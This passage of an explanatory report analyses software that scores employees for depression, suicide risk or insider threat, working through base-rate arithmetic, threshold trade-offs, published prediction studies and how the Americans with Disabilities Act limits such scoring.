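If the base rate is 10 percent, 1,000 employees have the condition and 9,000 do not. The system flags 800 of the 1,000. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 9,000, or 900 people. So 800 of the 1,700 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 47 percent. The same calculation gives much lower values for rarer conditions.

| Base rate | Employees with the condition | True flags | False flags | Cases missed | Positive predictive value |
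|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 200 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 2 | 0.8% |

The system is identical in all three rows. The number of false flags barely changes, because most of the staff are healthy in every row, while the number of true flags falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, only about one flag in 126 is correct.

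The bottom row shows 8,993 employees without a flag, only two of whom have the condition. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.98 percent of the people it clears are healthy, but that is only slightly higher than the 99.9 percent of all staff who were healthy before anyone installed the software.

### The formula, and a quicker version

The table is an application of Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem. The rule turns the probability of a flag given the condition, which a vendor can measure, into the probability of the condition given a flag, which an employer needs. If p is the base rate, then

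positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of all staff who receive a true flag, and the denominator adds the share who receive a false one. At a base rate of 1 percent, the share of flags that are true is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5 percent.

Using odds makes the calculation simple enough to do mentally. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 80 ÷ 10 = 8, so a flag is eight times as likely for someone with the condition as for someone without it. Multiplying the odds of having the condition before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 1 percent of people have the condition, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 8 to 99 after it. If 0.1 percent have it, the odds are 1 to 999 before and 8 to 999 after.

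*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of university slides, compares one medical test, with a likelihood ratio of 8.75, at two clinics. A patient who tests positive has an 8 percent chance of having the disease at the clinic where 1 percent of patients have it, and a 74 percent chance at the clinic where a quarter do. A vendor that tests its product on a group like the second clinic's patients and sells it for use on a group like the first's could quote a predictive value that is accurate for the test group but about nine times too high for the buyer's.

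At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the likelihood ratio must be 999 for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. If the sensitivity stays at 80 percent, the false positive rate can be no higher than 0.08 percent, so the specificity has to be about 99.92 percent. Raising the sensitivity alone would not be enough, because even if a system caught all ten cases, only about 1 percent of its flags would be right at a specificity of 90 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is below 0.08 percent, a vendor would need to test about 3,750 people who don't have the condition without flagging any of them.

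### How common the targets are

The base rate an employer puts into the formula has to match the condition and the period. It should come from surveys or records rather than intuition, since even PNNL's experts overestimated the probability of rare behaviour. The last column below again assumes 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| Target | Base rate | Expected among 10,000 people | Positive predictive value |
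|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive episode in the past year, US adults | 8.3% | 830 | 42% |
| Depression in the past week, adults in England | 3.3% | 330 | 21% |
| Self-harm within a year | 1.5% | 150 | 11% |
| First episode of a psychotic disorder within a year | 0.027% | 3 | 0.2% |
| Suicide within a year | 0.01% | 1 | 0.08% |

The two depression figures come from the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2021 and England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey of 2014. Much of the gap between them arises because the higher figure counts everyone who was depressed at some point in a year, including many who have since recovered. The lower figure is the better guide to how many employees are depressed on the day of a flag. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries to estimate the rate of new psychotic disorders. The figures for self-harm and suicide come from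 *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which took them from earlier research on the general population.

The prevalence of mania is harder to estimate. An older US survey estimated that 2.8 percent of adults had bipolar disorder in a given year, but most people with the disorder are not manic at any one time. All these figures describe whole populations, and severe illness is usually less common in a workforce, because people who are acutely psychotic or manic are often not at work.

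Serious insider harm has no agreed base rate, because organisations do not detect every case and seldom publish those they do. A rough estimate is possible for espionage. The cases Lang draws on come to about three convicted American spies a year since the Second World War, and in recent years around four million people have held US security clearances. That is less than one known spy per million cleared people per year. If a hundred times as many went undetected, the rate would still be below one in 10,000. Ordinary theft of files by people changing jobs must be far more common, so an employer should estimate it separately from its own records.

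In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI gave figures that look like an easy source of base rates for acute conditions. It estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, or 7 and 15 of every 10,000 users.

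Unlike a workforce, those users include students, retired people and people too ill to work. They chose to talk to the chatbot, often about things they would tell nobody else, whereas an employee in the company chat has strong reasons not to. The figures also count signs in messages, not diagnoses. Someone may be writing a story or asking on behalf of a friend, and many people in a crisis never mention it. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. This follows from the formula. If a detector wrongly flagged just 0.05 percent of users, those errors would make up most of a total of 0.07 percent. The estimates roughly indicate that, even where people confide freely, such signs appear in about one or two users per thousand in a week, but an employer should not use them as the rate among its staff.

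### Moving the threshold

An employer that finds 1,007 flags unmanageable can raise the threshold so that the system flags only the highest scores. This produces fewer false flags but misses more cases. The trade-off depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of healthy and unwell employees form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 80 percent sensitivity at 90 percent specificity. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, there are ten cases to find.

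| Specificity | Sensitivity | Flags | True flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1,007 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 42% | 104 | 4.2 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 17% | 12 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 99.997% | 3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |

This system misses 97 percent of the people it is supposed to find when its threshold is set high enough for half of its flags to be correct. A vendor can therefore advertise a high sensitivity and a high specificity that the product never achieves at the same threshold. A buyer should ask for both figures at the threshold it will actually use, along with the expected number of flags per week.

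Real data show the same pattern. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* describes models that used health records to predict suicide attempts within 90 days of a patient's visit. With the threshold set to flag the top 1 percent by predicted risk, the best model identified 18 percent of the attempts, and 11 percent of its flags were correct.

### Scoring the same people every week

The calculations so far assume that the system scores everyone once. Workplace software usually scores people every week or every day, so each healthy employee has many chances to receive a false flag. Suppose the false positive rate is 1 percent per week. A healthy employee's chance of avoiding a false flag for a year is 0.99 to the 52nd power, or 59 percent. The other 41 percent of healthy staff, about 4,100 people in this workforce, would be flagged at least once. A daily score with a false positive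 rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about 22 percent of healthy staff at least once over 250 working days.

Those calculations assume that the system's mistakes are independent from week to week, but the cause of a mistake often lasts. A night worker logs in at odd hours every week, someone writing in a second language keeps writing short messages, and an employee with a chronic illness may have an irregular pattern for years. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt*, which describes a model built on health records, found that most of the model's false positives had many of the strong risk predictors that true cases had. Such patients would probably score high again.

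When false flags cluster on the same people, fewer people are flagged, but those who are tend to be flagged repeatedly, which is worse for them. If 5 percent of healthy staff have a 15 percent chance of a false flag each week and the rest have a chance of about 0.26 percent, the average is still 1 percent and the total number of false flags is unchanged. About 17 percent of healthy staff now receive at least one in a year, instead of 41 percent, but the 5 percent at higher risk, some 500 people, get about eight each. A manager who sees an employee's fifth flag may take it as confirmation of the first four, when the system has only repeated one mistake. Before buying a system, an employer can ask what share of unaffected people it flags at least once in a year and how repeat flags are distributed.

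Frequent scoring also lowers the base rate to use in the formula. If one employee in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, the rate for any particular week is about one in 520,000. A warning is most useful when it covers a short period, but the shorter the period, the less likely the event is to occur in it.

### Why accuracy figures hide the problem

At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the example system classifies 8,999 of the 10,000 employees correctly, so its accuracy is 90 percent. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 percent accurate.

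Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this objection about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They found it difficult or impossible to judge most published tests by this standard because base rates were "virtually never reported". They also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy, an observation that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later took up. The same confusion leads a manager to hear "it detects 80 percent of cases" as "80 percent of the people it flags are cases".

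Vrieze's slides give a real example from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Researchers have used one of its scales to detect exaggerated symptoms, and at one cut-off it has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 68 percent. In a group where 45 percent of people are exaggerating their symptoms, using the scale classifies 82 percent of people correctly, compared with 55 percent for assuming that nobody is exaggerating. In a group where 16 percent are exaggerating, the scale classifies 74 percent correctly, compared with 84 percent for the same assumption. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the scale is more accurate than the assumption only in the first group.

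Instead of simple accuracy, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. PRODIGAL's AUC averaged 0.85. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it a fair way to compare two systems but also means it doesn't show an employer what a flag means. It measures how often a random case scores higher than a random non-case, whereas in the example there are 999 healthy employees for each unwell one, and some of the 999 will have high scores by chance. Under the bell-curve assumption, the example system has an AUC of about 0.93. Most researchers would call that excellent, but at a base rate of 0.1 percent, 99 percent of the system's flags are wrong.

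### Insider-threat results at a realistic base rate

Computer security researchers faced this problem with break-ins before they tried to detect troubled employees. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, would account for 20 of them. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. At one in 1,000, it would produce about 50 false alarms for every real one.

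Axelsson thought the officer would then stop paying attention. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He compared his requirement with published tests and found that systems looking for unusual behaviour, as PRODIGAL does, had false alarm rates orders of magnitude too high. Some other systems came close to meeting it, but he doubted their results would hold on real networks. His numbers were assumptions and concerned events rather than people, but the argument applies to any search for something rare in a large log.

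Recent papers still leave this calculation to the reader. Koli, Kalra and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Driven IRM* that an insider-risk product from their company, Vectoredge, detects 85 percent of threats with a false positive rate of 17 percent, down from 42 percent for the company's older rule-based score. That is an improvement, but the likelihood ratio is only 5. If the rates apply to employees and ten in 10,000 are malicious, the product would flag 8.5 of the ten and about 1,700 innocent colleagues, so about one flag in 200 would be right.

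Koli and colleagues do not make clear whether their rates refer to employees, sessions or single actions, which makes an enormous difference for a system that processes up to ten million log events a day. Their figures are also inconsistent, because a system that detects 85 percent of threats must miss 15 percent, not the 12 percent they report. A buyer should ask what was counted before calculating anything else.

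*Development of a smart personnel security system using machine learning* (Bilychenko, Kasianova and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100 percent detection rate with no false positives. The study used an artificial data set in which about 70 of 1,000 employees are insiders, already a very high rate, and picked 20 insiders and 30 others from it. The test group had 19 people, 13 of them (68 percent) insiders, so the claim of no false positives rests on the other six. A system that wrongly flags one innocent person in ten would still flag none of those six more than half the time.

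Their second model also found every insider and had an F1 score of 84 percent. The sample had 13 insiders and six other people, so the model must have wrongly flagged five of the six. Flagging all 19 people would have scored 81 percent. In a workforce of 10,000 with ten insiders, a model with that false-positive rate would flag more than 8,300 people.

### What suicide prediction has shown

Suicide prediction is the closest thing to a full-scale test of the idea, because researchers have had millions of medical records and recorded outcomes to work with. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 models in 2019 and concluded that the models classified people accurately overall "but their accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero", as quoted in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*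 summarises what appears to be the same review, reporting an overall accuracy of 0.80 or more and an accuracy in predicting events of 0.01 or less for most models.

A later review by Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of machine learning, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the models flagged 45 percent of the people who died by suicide, at a specificity of 95 percent. The base rate in those studies was 0.7 percent, so about 6 percent of the people flagged died by suicide. For hospital-treated self-harm, the figure was 17 percent. Spittal and colleagues judged the models no better than the older paper-based risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

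In their review, accuracy also varied with study design. Studies of self-harm that compared known cases with chosen controls, often in equal numbers, had a pooled AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82 percent. Studies that followed whole groups had an AUC of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 46 percent. A vendor that tests its product on a balanced sample may overstate the product's accuracy in the same way, and this problem is separate from the base rate.

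In a group of 10,000 employees, one of whom will die by suicide in the next year, a model with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would flag about 500 people. The chance that they included that one person would be slightly less than even. These models use diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, which are far more informative about suicide risk than login times are.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. When researchers tested models on new groups of patients, the median C index (the same measure as the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.81, which is comparable to that of models doctors routinely use in heart and lung medicine. The review identified five models that did well on new patients and called blanket criticism of self-harm and suicide prediction models "not evidence-based".

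Seyedsalehi and colleagues base their case partly on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 2 percent risk, about 20 of them will have the event. The model's predictions are accurate even though 98 percent of those patients won't have the event, and a doctor deciding whom to see first may do better with that number than with a hunch. The two reviews therefore conflict less than they appear to, because Spittal and colleagues ask whether a flag identifies the right people, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues also ask whether a probability is accurate.

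The second review, however, gives employers little encouragement. The five models are for people with severe mental illness or patients who have just had a medical or mental health appointment. Researchers had tested only 8 percent of the 167 models on new groups, and had checked calibration in the original study for only 9 percent. Models trained on a sample with extra cases added or healthy people removed, like the one Bilychenko and colleagues used, tended to overestimate risk badly unless corrected afterwards. Even the better models could be wrong at the highest scores, where people are flagged. In one test, the models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk two- to four-fold for patients above the 99.5th percentile.

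### When a low predictive value is good enough

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could be fatal. Defenders of risk scoring can fairly make the same argument for offering flagged employees help, if the offer is kind and private.

Vrieze's slides show that the same probability can justify different decisions, depending on how much harm is assigned to each outcome. In an example with invented numbers, a patient has a plan for suicide but denies any intention to carry it out, and the chance of death is assumed to be 1 percent. If an unnecessary stay in hospital counts as 100 units of harm and a preventable death as 225, the expected harm is 99 units from admitting the patient and 2.25 from not doing so. If the stay counts as one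 unit and the death as 1,000, admission is clearly better, with an expected harm of 0.99 units against 10.

The net benefit of a system expresses this trade-off as one number. It is the number of true flags minus the weighted number of false flags, divided by the total number of people. The weight is the harm of a false flag relative to the benefit of a true one. In the example, a base rate of 0.1 percent gives about 125 false flags for each true one, so acting on the flags does more good than harm only if the benefit of reaching one person in need exceeds the harm of 125 mistaken approaches. The ratio is about 12 at a base rate of 1 percent and close to one at 10 percent. At 125 false flags per true one, referring employees to a confidential counsellor might still do more good than harm, but suspending them or sending a note to their managers almost certainly would not.

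The employer could also make the same offer to everyone, which requires no score. This would reach the two people the system misses but add 8,991 unneeded offers, or about 4,500 for each extra person reached. So in this example, flagging is the best policy only if the benefit of reaching someone is between 125 and 4,500 times the harm of a mistaken approach. Below that range, the employer should do nothing with the scores, and above it, the employer should offer help to all staff. A cheaper and kinder response strengthens the argument for offering it to everyone. These calculations also leave out the cost of monitoring 10,000 people, which would narrow the range.

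Expensive help is different, because an employer or health service cannot give it to everyone. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which, at 95 percent specificity, a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the test found at least 17 percent of cases, and cognitive behavioural therapy could be if it found at least 36 percent. Existing models reach those levels among patients. Spittal and colleagues object that a test that finds fewer than half the cases leaves most people who need help without it. That objection is strong if the test decides who gets any care, but weaker if everyone keeps their ordinary care and the test only adds to it.

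### Concentrating on a smaller group

Models can also identify a small group that accounts for much of the risk. In one study that Spittal and colleagues describe, the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores accounted for 43 percent of suicide attempts and 48 percent of suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic with time for one patient in twenty would reach far more of the patients who will attempt suicide by using that list than by choosing at random. Most people on the list would still not attempt suicide, and people not on it would make more than half of the attempts.

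*Development of an early-warning system* goes further and recommends outreach to false positives, since they share many characteristics with people who attempt suicide. This makes sense for patients whose records contain serious risk factors, because a false positive among them is only someone who did not attempt suicide within the year. It makes less sense for telemetry, because a wrongly flagged employee may have nothing more in common with a depressed colleague than late logins, which are no reason to offer treatment.

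An employer could instead start with a group in which the base rate is already high. Spittal and colleagues put the chance of self-harm at 6.5 percent in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital and 16 percent in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a flag's predictive value would be 41 percent in the first group and 66 percent in the second, compared with 0.1 percent for suicide in the general population. But employers usually do not know who belongs to these groups. The chance of self-harm is also lower over the shorter periods in which help is most urgent, and is 2.1 percent in the four weeks after discharge from a psychiatric hospital.

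Security teams can use this option more easily by limiting a check on large downloads to people who have resigned and have access to valuable files. They can identify this group without inferring anything about anyone's mind. If theft is ten times as common in this group as in the whole workforce, the odds that a flag is right are ten times as high, provided the check works equally well there.

### Adding a second test

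Doctors rarely treat a patient based on one screening result, and a careful employer might likewise use the score only to decide who gets a closer look. Suppose that at a base rate of 0.1 percent, everyone flagged takes a second test of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first. On average, the second test flags 6.4 of the 8 true cases and about 100 of the 999 healthy people. The predictive value rises from 0.8 percent to about 6 percent. The odds that a person is a true case are 1 to 999 before testing and 64 to 999 after two flags. Together, the two tests miss an average of 3.6 of the ten cases.

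The weak point in adding a second test is the assumption that it is independent of the first. According to Vrieze's slides, independent and valid evidence is ideal but rare, and correlated tests are tricky to combine. A second algorithm that reads the same logs will often make the same mistake about the same night worker. If its errors matched the first one's exactly, the predictive value would stay at 0.8 percent. Having a language model review the flagged employee's messages is a partial improvement at best, particularly if someone tells it about the flag.

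A second test of a different kind can do much more, especially for common conditions. At England's depression rate of 3.3 percent, the system flags 1,231 of the 10,000 employees, of whom 264 are depressed. If all 1,231 then filled in the PHQ-9, and it worked as well as it did in the studies that Levis and colleagues pooled, it would pick out about 232 depressed employees and 145 others, a predictive value of 62 percent. Giving the questionnaire to all 10,000 without any monitoring would find about 290 of the 330 depressed employees, but would also pick out some 1,450 who are not depressed. Using the telemetry first would therefore save a good deal of follow-up work but miss 58 depressed employees whom the questionnaire alone would have found. This comparison assumes that the software is as accurate as in the example and that employees answer honestly after learning why they were asked.

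For rare conditions, the second test has to be extremely accurate. Raising the predictive value from 0.8 percent to 50 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 125, such as a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.3 percent specificity would have. A thorough clinical assessment might come close for a current psychotic episode, which a clinician can observe. No interview predicts suicide or sabotage months ahead nearly that accurately. The employer would also have to send 1,007 people for assessment to find about seven, and explain to the other thousand why it had selected them.

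Spittal and colleagues checked the two-stage plan for suicide screening against twelve accepted principles for medical screening programmes, including a clearly defined target population, a test that performs well enough, and benefits that outweigh the harms. They found that the algorithms met one principle, an adequate understanding of how common the problem is, and partly met another, an agreed course of action after a positive result.

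## Checking the system against US disability and employment law

An American employer that sent those 1,007 people for assessment would be requiring medical examinations, which the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 restricts. The scoring itself may violate the ADA before anyone sees a clinician. The Act bars employers with fifteen or more employees from discriminating against people with physical or mental disabilities, and it limits what those employers may find out about any employee's health.

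That limit is in 42 U.S.C. 12112(d)(4). An employer may not require an employee to have a medical examination, or ask whether an employee has a disability or how severe it is, unless the examination or question is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the Act's employment rules, and its *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) states that the limit protects every employee, with or without a disability, so a healthy person can challenge the scoring too. The guidance does not bind courts, but judges often consult it.

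### Whether a score is a medical examination

The EEOC defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. It lists seven factors to consider.

| EEOC factor | A score built from messages and logins |
|---|---|
| A health professional gives the test | No |
| A health professional interprets the result | Usually no, unless flags go to a company doctor or psychologist |
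| The test's purpose is to reveal an impairment | Depends on what the vendor built and advertises |
| The test is invasive | Not physically |
| The test measures task performance, or the body's response to a task | Task performance for typing, bodily response for a wristband |
| The test normally takes place in a medical setting | No |
| The test uses medical equipment | No |

The EEOC warns that one factor may be enough, even though the employer would win on a simple count of the factors. In the best-known case on psychological testing at work, *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the Seventh Circuit based its decision largely on the test's purpose.

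Three brothers worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents furniture and appliances. Anyone who wanted a promotion had to take a set of tests that included 502 questions from the MMPI, the personality questionnaire in Vrieze's example. One true-or-false statement was "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from." The company refused to consider anyone for promotion who had more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests, and all three brothers had more than 12.

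Rent-A-Center argued that it used the questionnaire to measure personality and mood, not illness. No psychologist interpreted the answers, and the trial judge found that the company had used a "vocational" scoring method, which focuses more on personality traits than the clinical method does. The company said an applicant might score high for depression because he had lost his keys that morning. The appeals judges asked why an employer would refuse to promote somebody for that. They reasoned that either the test was a very poor guide to who would make a good manager, or it measured more than a passing mood. They also thought that a person with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and lose the promotion, whatever the company meant to measure. They ruled that the test was a medical examination because it was partly a tool for revealing mental illness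 and hurt the prospects of people with mental illnesses.

The ruling is limited because both sides agreed to treat the brothers as job applicants, to whom employers may not give any medical exam before offering the job, and because Rent-A-Center never argued that the test was a business necessity. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split over such tests between the Seventh Circuit and another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, and supports the Seventh's position. In *Miller v. City of Springfield* (1998), the Eighth Circuit had accepted an MMPI result as a reason to reject a police recruit, but screening is easier to justify for police work.

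The brothers knew they were taking a test, whereas telemetry software makes inferences from existing records. It is uncertain how a court would treat those inferences.

An employer could argue that the statute doesn't cover software that reads old logs, because it restricts *requiring* an examination and making inquiries *of an employee*, and the software works without employees having to do or answer anything. The EEOC lets a manager ask an employee who looks tired whether they are feeling okay, so an employer could also say that its software only detects what an attentive supervisor would notice. The EEOC does not generally count tests of honesty, preferences or habits as medical. Its *Questions and Answers*, a shorter companion to the guidance, describes a medical examination as one "usually given by a health care professional or in a medical setting".

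An employee could reply that the EEOC's full definition depends on what information a procedure seeks and does not mention whether the person takes part. A laboratory that secretly runs a second test on a blood sample has still tested the patient. The EEOC also treats questions to an employee's co-worker, relative or doctor about a disability as disability-related inquiries, so an employer can make such an inquiry without speaking to the employee. The EEOC (2024) stated that employers who make staff wear devices that collect health data may be conducting medical examinations, even though the wearer answers no questions. However, the agency has since removed the fact sheet containing that advice, and monitoring heart rate is closer to medicine than monitoring keyboard use.

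The employee seems to have the better argument when a product aims to detect a clinical condition. Autumn built its product around PHQ-9 answers, so a score for a named employee would be hard to distinguish from the depression scale in *Karraker*. The same is true of asking a language model to find employees who sound hopeless. PRODIGAL's score measured only how unusual a day's activity was, so the argument against it is much weaker. The PNNL model falls somewhere in between because it has indicators for stress and disengagement. A true team average is not information about an individual, but a buyer should ask whether the software first scores each person and who can see those scores.

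Vendors who market their product as a wellbeing tool but call it a productivity tool when asked about the law will face the Seventh Circuit's question of why an employer would care that an applicant had lost his keys on the morning of a test. If the score reflects only passing moods, it is unclear why an employer would pay for it.

The EEOC treats an employee who competes for a new job, such as a promotion, as an applicant. If the score counts as a medical examination, the employer may not use it before making an offer, even if it is relevant to the job.

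### What business necessity requires

If the score is a medical examination, the employer must justify it, usually by showing that it "has a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence," that a medical condition will impair an employee's ability to do essential parts of the job or make the employee a direct threat. The employer must have that evidence, or have it reasonably available, before examining employees or asking about their health. The belief must concern the particular employee and position, and general assumptions are not enough.

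Scoring a whole workforce reverses this order, because the employer examines everyone first to find out whom to worry about. The EEOC permits periodic medical examinations only in narrow circumstances, mainly for jobs that affect public safety, and even then the examinations must address specific job-related concerns.

An employer might accept this but argue that the score is only a reason to order an examination, not an examination itself. The closest comparison in the EEOC's guidance is a tip from another person. The EEOC suggests considering how well the informant knows the employee, how they learned the information, their possible motive, how serious the condition is and what other evidence there is. In one of its examples, an employee named Kim takes extra leave after her mother's death, and a rumour spreads that she was being treated for depression. A colleague tells the manager that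 people say she talks to herself and threatens them. He has not seen this himself, nor has the manager, who sees Kim every day, and none of the co-workers the manager speaks to confirms it. The EEOC concludes that the employer may not ask Kim about her health or send her to a doctor.

A flag is often worse evidence than Dave's report, because the manager could ask Dave how he knew, while a language model's explanation of a flag may be made up. A low positive predictive value also counts against the employer, since a belief based on a flag is hard to call reasonable when more than nine in ten such flags are wrong.

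The guidance gives employers more room when the evidence comes from the employee's work. In another example, Sally, a tax auditor, has for two months completed a third fewer audits than the average for her unit and made many mistakes. When her supervisor asks about her poor performance, she explains that her lupus medication makes her lethargic. The supervisor may then ask about the medication and its likely duration. Telemetry could have revealed the shortfall in audits, and an employer is free to raise it, but Sally was the one who brought up her illness. If she had refused to discuss it, the employer could have disciplined her for the errors as it would anyone else.

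### Direct threat

Security vendors will be more interested in the other justification, direct threat, which the Act defines as a significant risk to the health or safety of others that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate. EEOC regulations extend the definition to risks to the employee's own health or safety, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002). Theft and leaking do not normally endanger anyone's health or safety, so an employer could not use this standard to defend a psychological examination intended to prevent them.

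When the concern is violence or suicide, the regulations require the employer to consider how long the risk will last, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it might happen. The employer must assess the individual employee's present ability to do the job safely, using reasonable medical judgement based on current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence. A risk score addresses likelihood at most, and it is based on other people who produced similar data. The EEOC tells employers to be cautious about relying solely on their own doctor when the employee's doctor disagrees, and a risk score deserves less deference than either doctor's opinion because the software has not examined the employee.

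These laws do not prevent an employer from responding to threats. The employee in PRODIGAL's "Conspiracy Theory" scenario threatens the organisation and deletes shared files. An employer can cut off that person's access and call the police because of what they did, without deciding whether they are ill. The same conduct gives the employer objective evidence to justify requiring a medical examination before the person returns.

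### Voluntary programmes and confidential records

The Act makes an exception for voluntary medical examinations that are part of an employee health programme. Manatt's *EEOC Weighs In On Wearables* lists the voluntary use of wearables in such a programme among the few uses that the EEOC's 2024 fact sheet allowed. In the EEOC's view, a programme is voluntary if the employer neither requires employees to take part nor penalises those who decline.

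It is less clear how large a reward an employer may offer. The EEOC once allowed incentives worth up to 30 percent of the cost of an individual's health insurance, but a federal court rejected that rule in 2017, and the agency withdrew a proposed replacement in 2021. Groom's *Wellness Programs Under Scrutiny in EEOC's New Wearable Devices Guidance* notes that these issues may arise whenever a health programme ties money or benefits to wearing a device.

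Autumn's vendor said that employees opted in, which is the right starting point. An employer could not plausibly claim the exception for software that reads the whole company's chat by default. The exception would also be hard to claim if managers could see who had declined, since employees might reasonably expect to be penalized for declining.

Employers must treat information from a medical examination or inquiry as a confidential medical record, even if the employee volunteered for the programme, and keep it apart from ordinary personnel files. Managers may learn about necessary work restrictions and accommodations, first-aid and safety staff may learn what they need for an emergency, and government investigators may use it to check compliance. A dashboard that shows a line manager or security analyst a named employee's depression score serves none of these purposes.

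If the score is not medical, however, this confidentiality rule may not cover it, and the employee would have to rely on state privacy law. The Karraker brothers also brought a state privacy claim, complaining that Rent-A-Center had left test results in personnel files and that somebody could have seen them in the fax machine. The Seventh Circuit rejected the claim because they could not show that anyone had disclosed the results.

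### How a false positive creates liability

An employee whom software wrongly flags for depression may have no disability, but the ADA also protects people whom their employer "regards as" having one. The employee must show that the employer took a prohibited action, such as a dismissal or demotion, because of an actual or perceived impairment. Since Congress broadened this protection in 2008, the employee has not had to show that the employer thought the impairment limited them. The main exception covers impairments that are both minor and likely to last six months or less.

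Suppose a manager sees a depression flag on a healthy employee and takes them off an important client account. The employee could sue, and the flag would be dated, written evidence of what the manager believed. The employee would find it much harder to prove that the manager had acted on a private hunch.

An employer may be able to defend itself by showing, for example, that the manager would have made the same decision anyway, or that nobody understood the score to refer to an impairment. The second defence would be easier to make if the tool labelled people "high insider risk" rather than "unstable".

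The employer might also argue that the score was a forecast. In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe* (2019), a railway refused to hire an applicant with obesity because it feared he would develop conditions, such as sleep apnoea, that might suddenly incapacitate him. The Seventh Circuit held that the Act's "regarded as" clause covers impairments an employer believes a person has now, not ones it expects later. A product that predicts next year's depression may therefore create less liability under this clause than one that detects current depression. The distinction is odd from the employee's side, since they could lose the job either way, and few vendors make clear whether their product predicts or detects.

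People who qualify for protection only because their employer regards them as disabled have no right to an accommodation. A wrongly flagged employee can therefore contest a demotion but cannot use the flag to demand different working hours.

### Scores that penalise a disability without detecting it

A separate provision of the Act applies even if the employer isn't trying to learn about anyone's health. An employer may not use tests or selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employee whose medication causes morning drowsiness may lose points for late logins, and an autistic employee who mutes the chat may lose points for slow replies. If the employer then uses the total score to decide whom to promote or dismiss, it has to show that early logins and quick replies matter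 for that job. That may well be true on a support desk, but it is hard to show for someone who writes software alone.

The Act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which are changes to the job or its rules that let a person with a disability work on equal terms, unless the changes would cause the employer undue hardship. For a scoring system, accommodations could include excluding periods of leave, measuring finished work instead of activity, or leaving the person out of the scoring. These changes cost little, so an employer would have trouble showing hardship. But employees can ask for them only if they know that the system exists and what it measures.

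The duty to accommodate normally covers only limitations that the employer knows about, and it usually begins when the employee asks for help. In separate guidance, the EEOC says an employer should raise the matter itself if it knows an employee has a disability and has reason to know that the disability is both causing problems at work and preventing the employee from asking. Severe depression, for example, can prevent an employee from asking for help.

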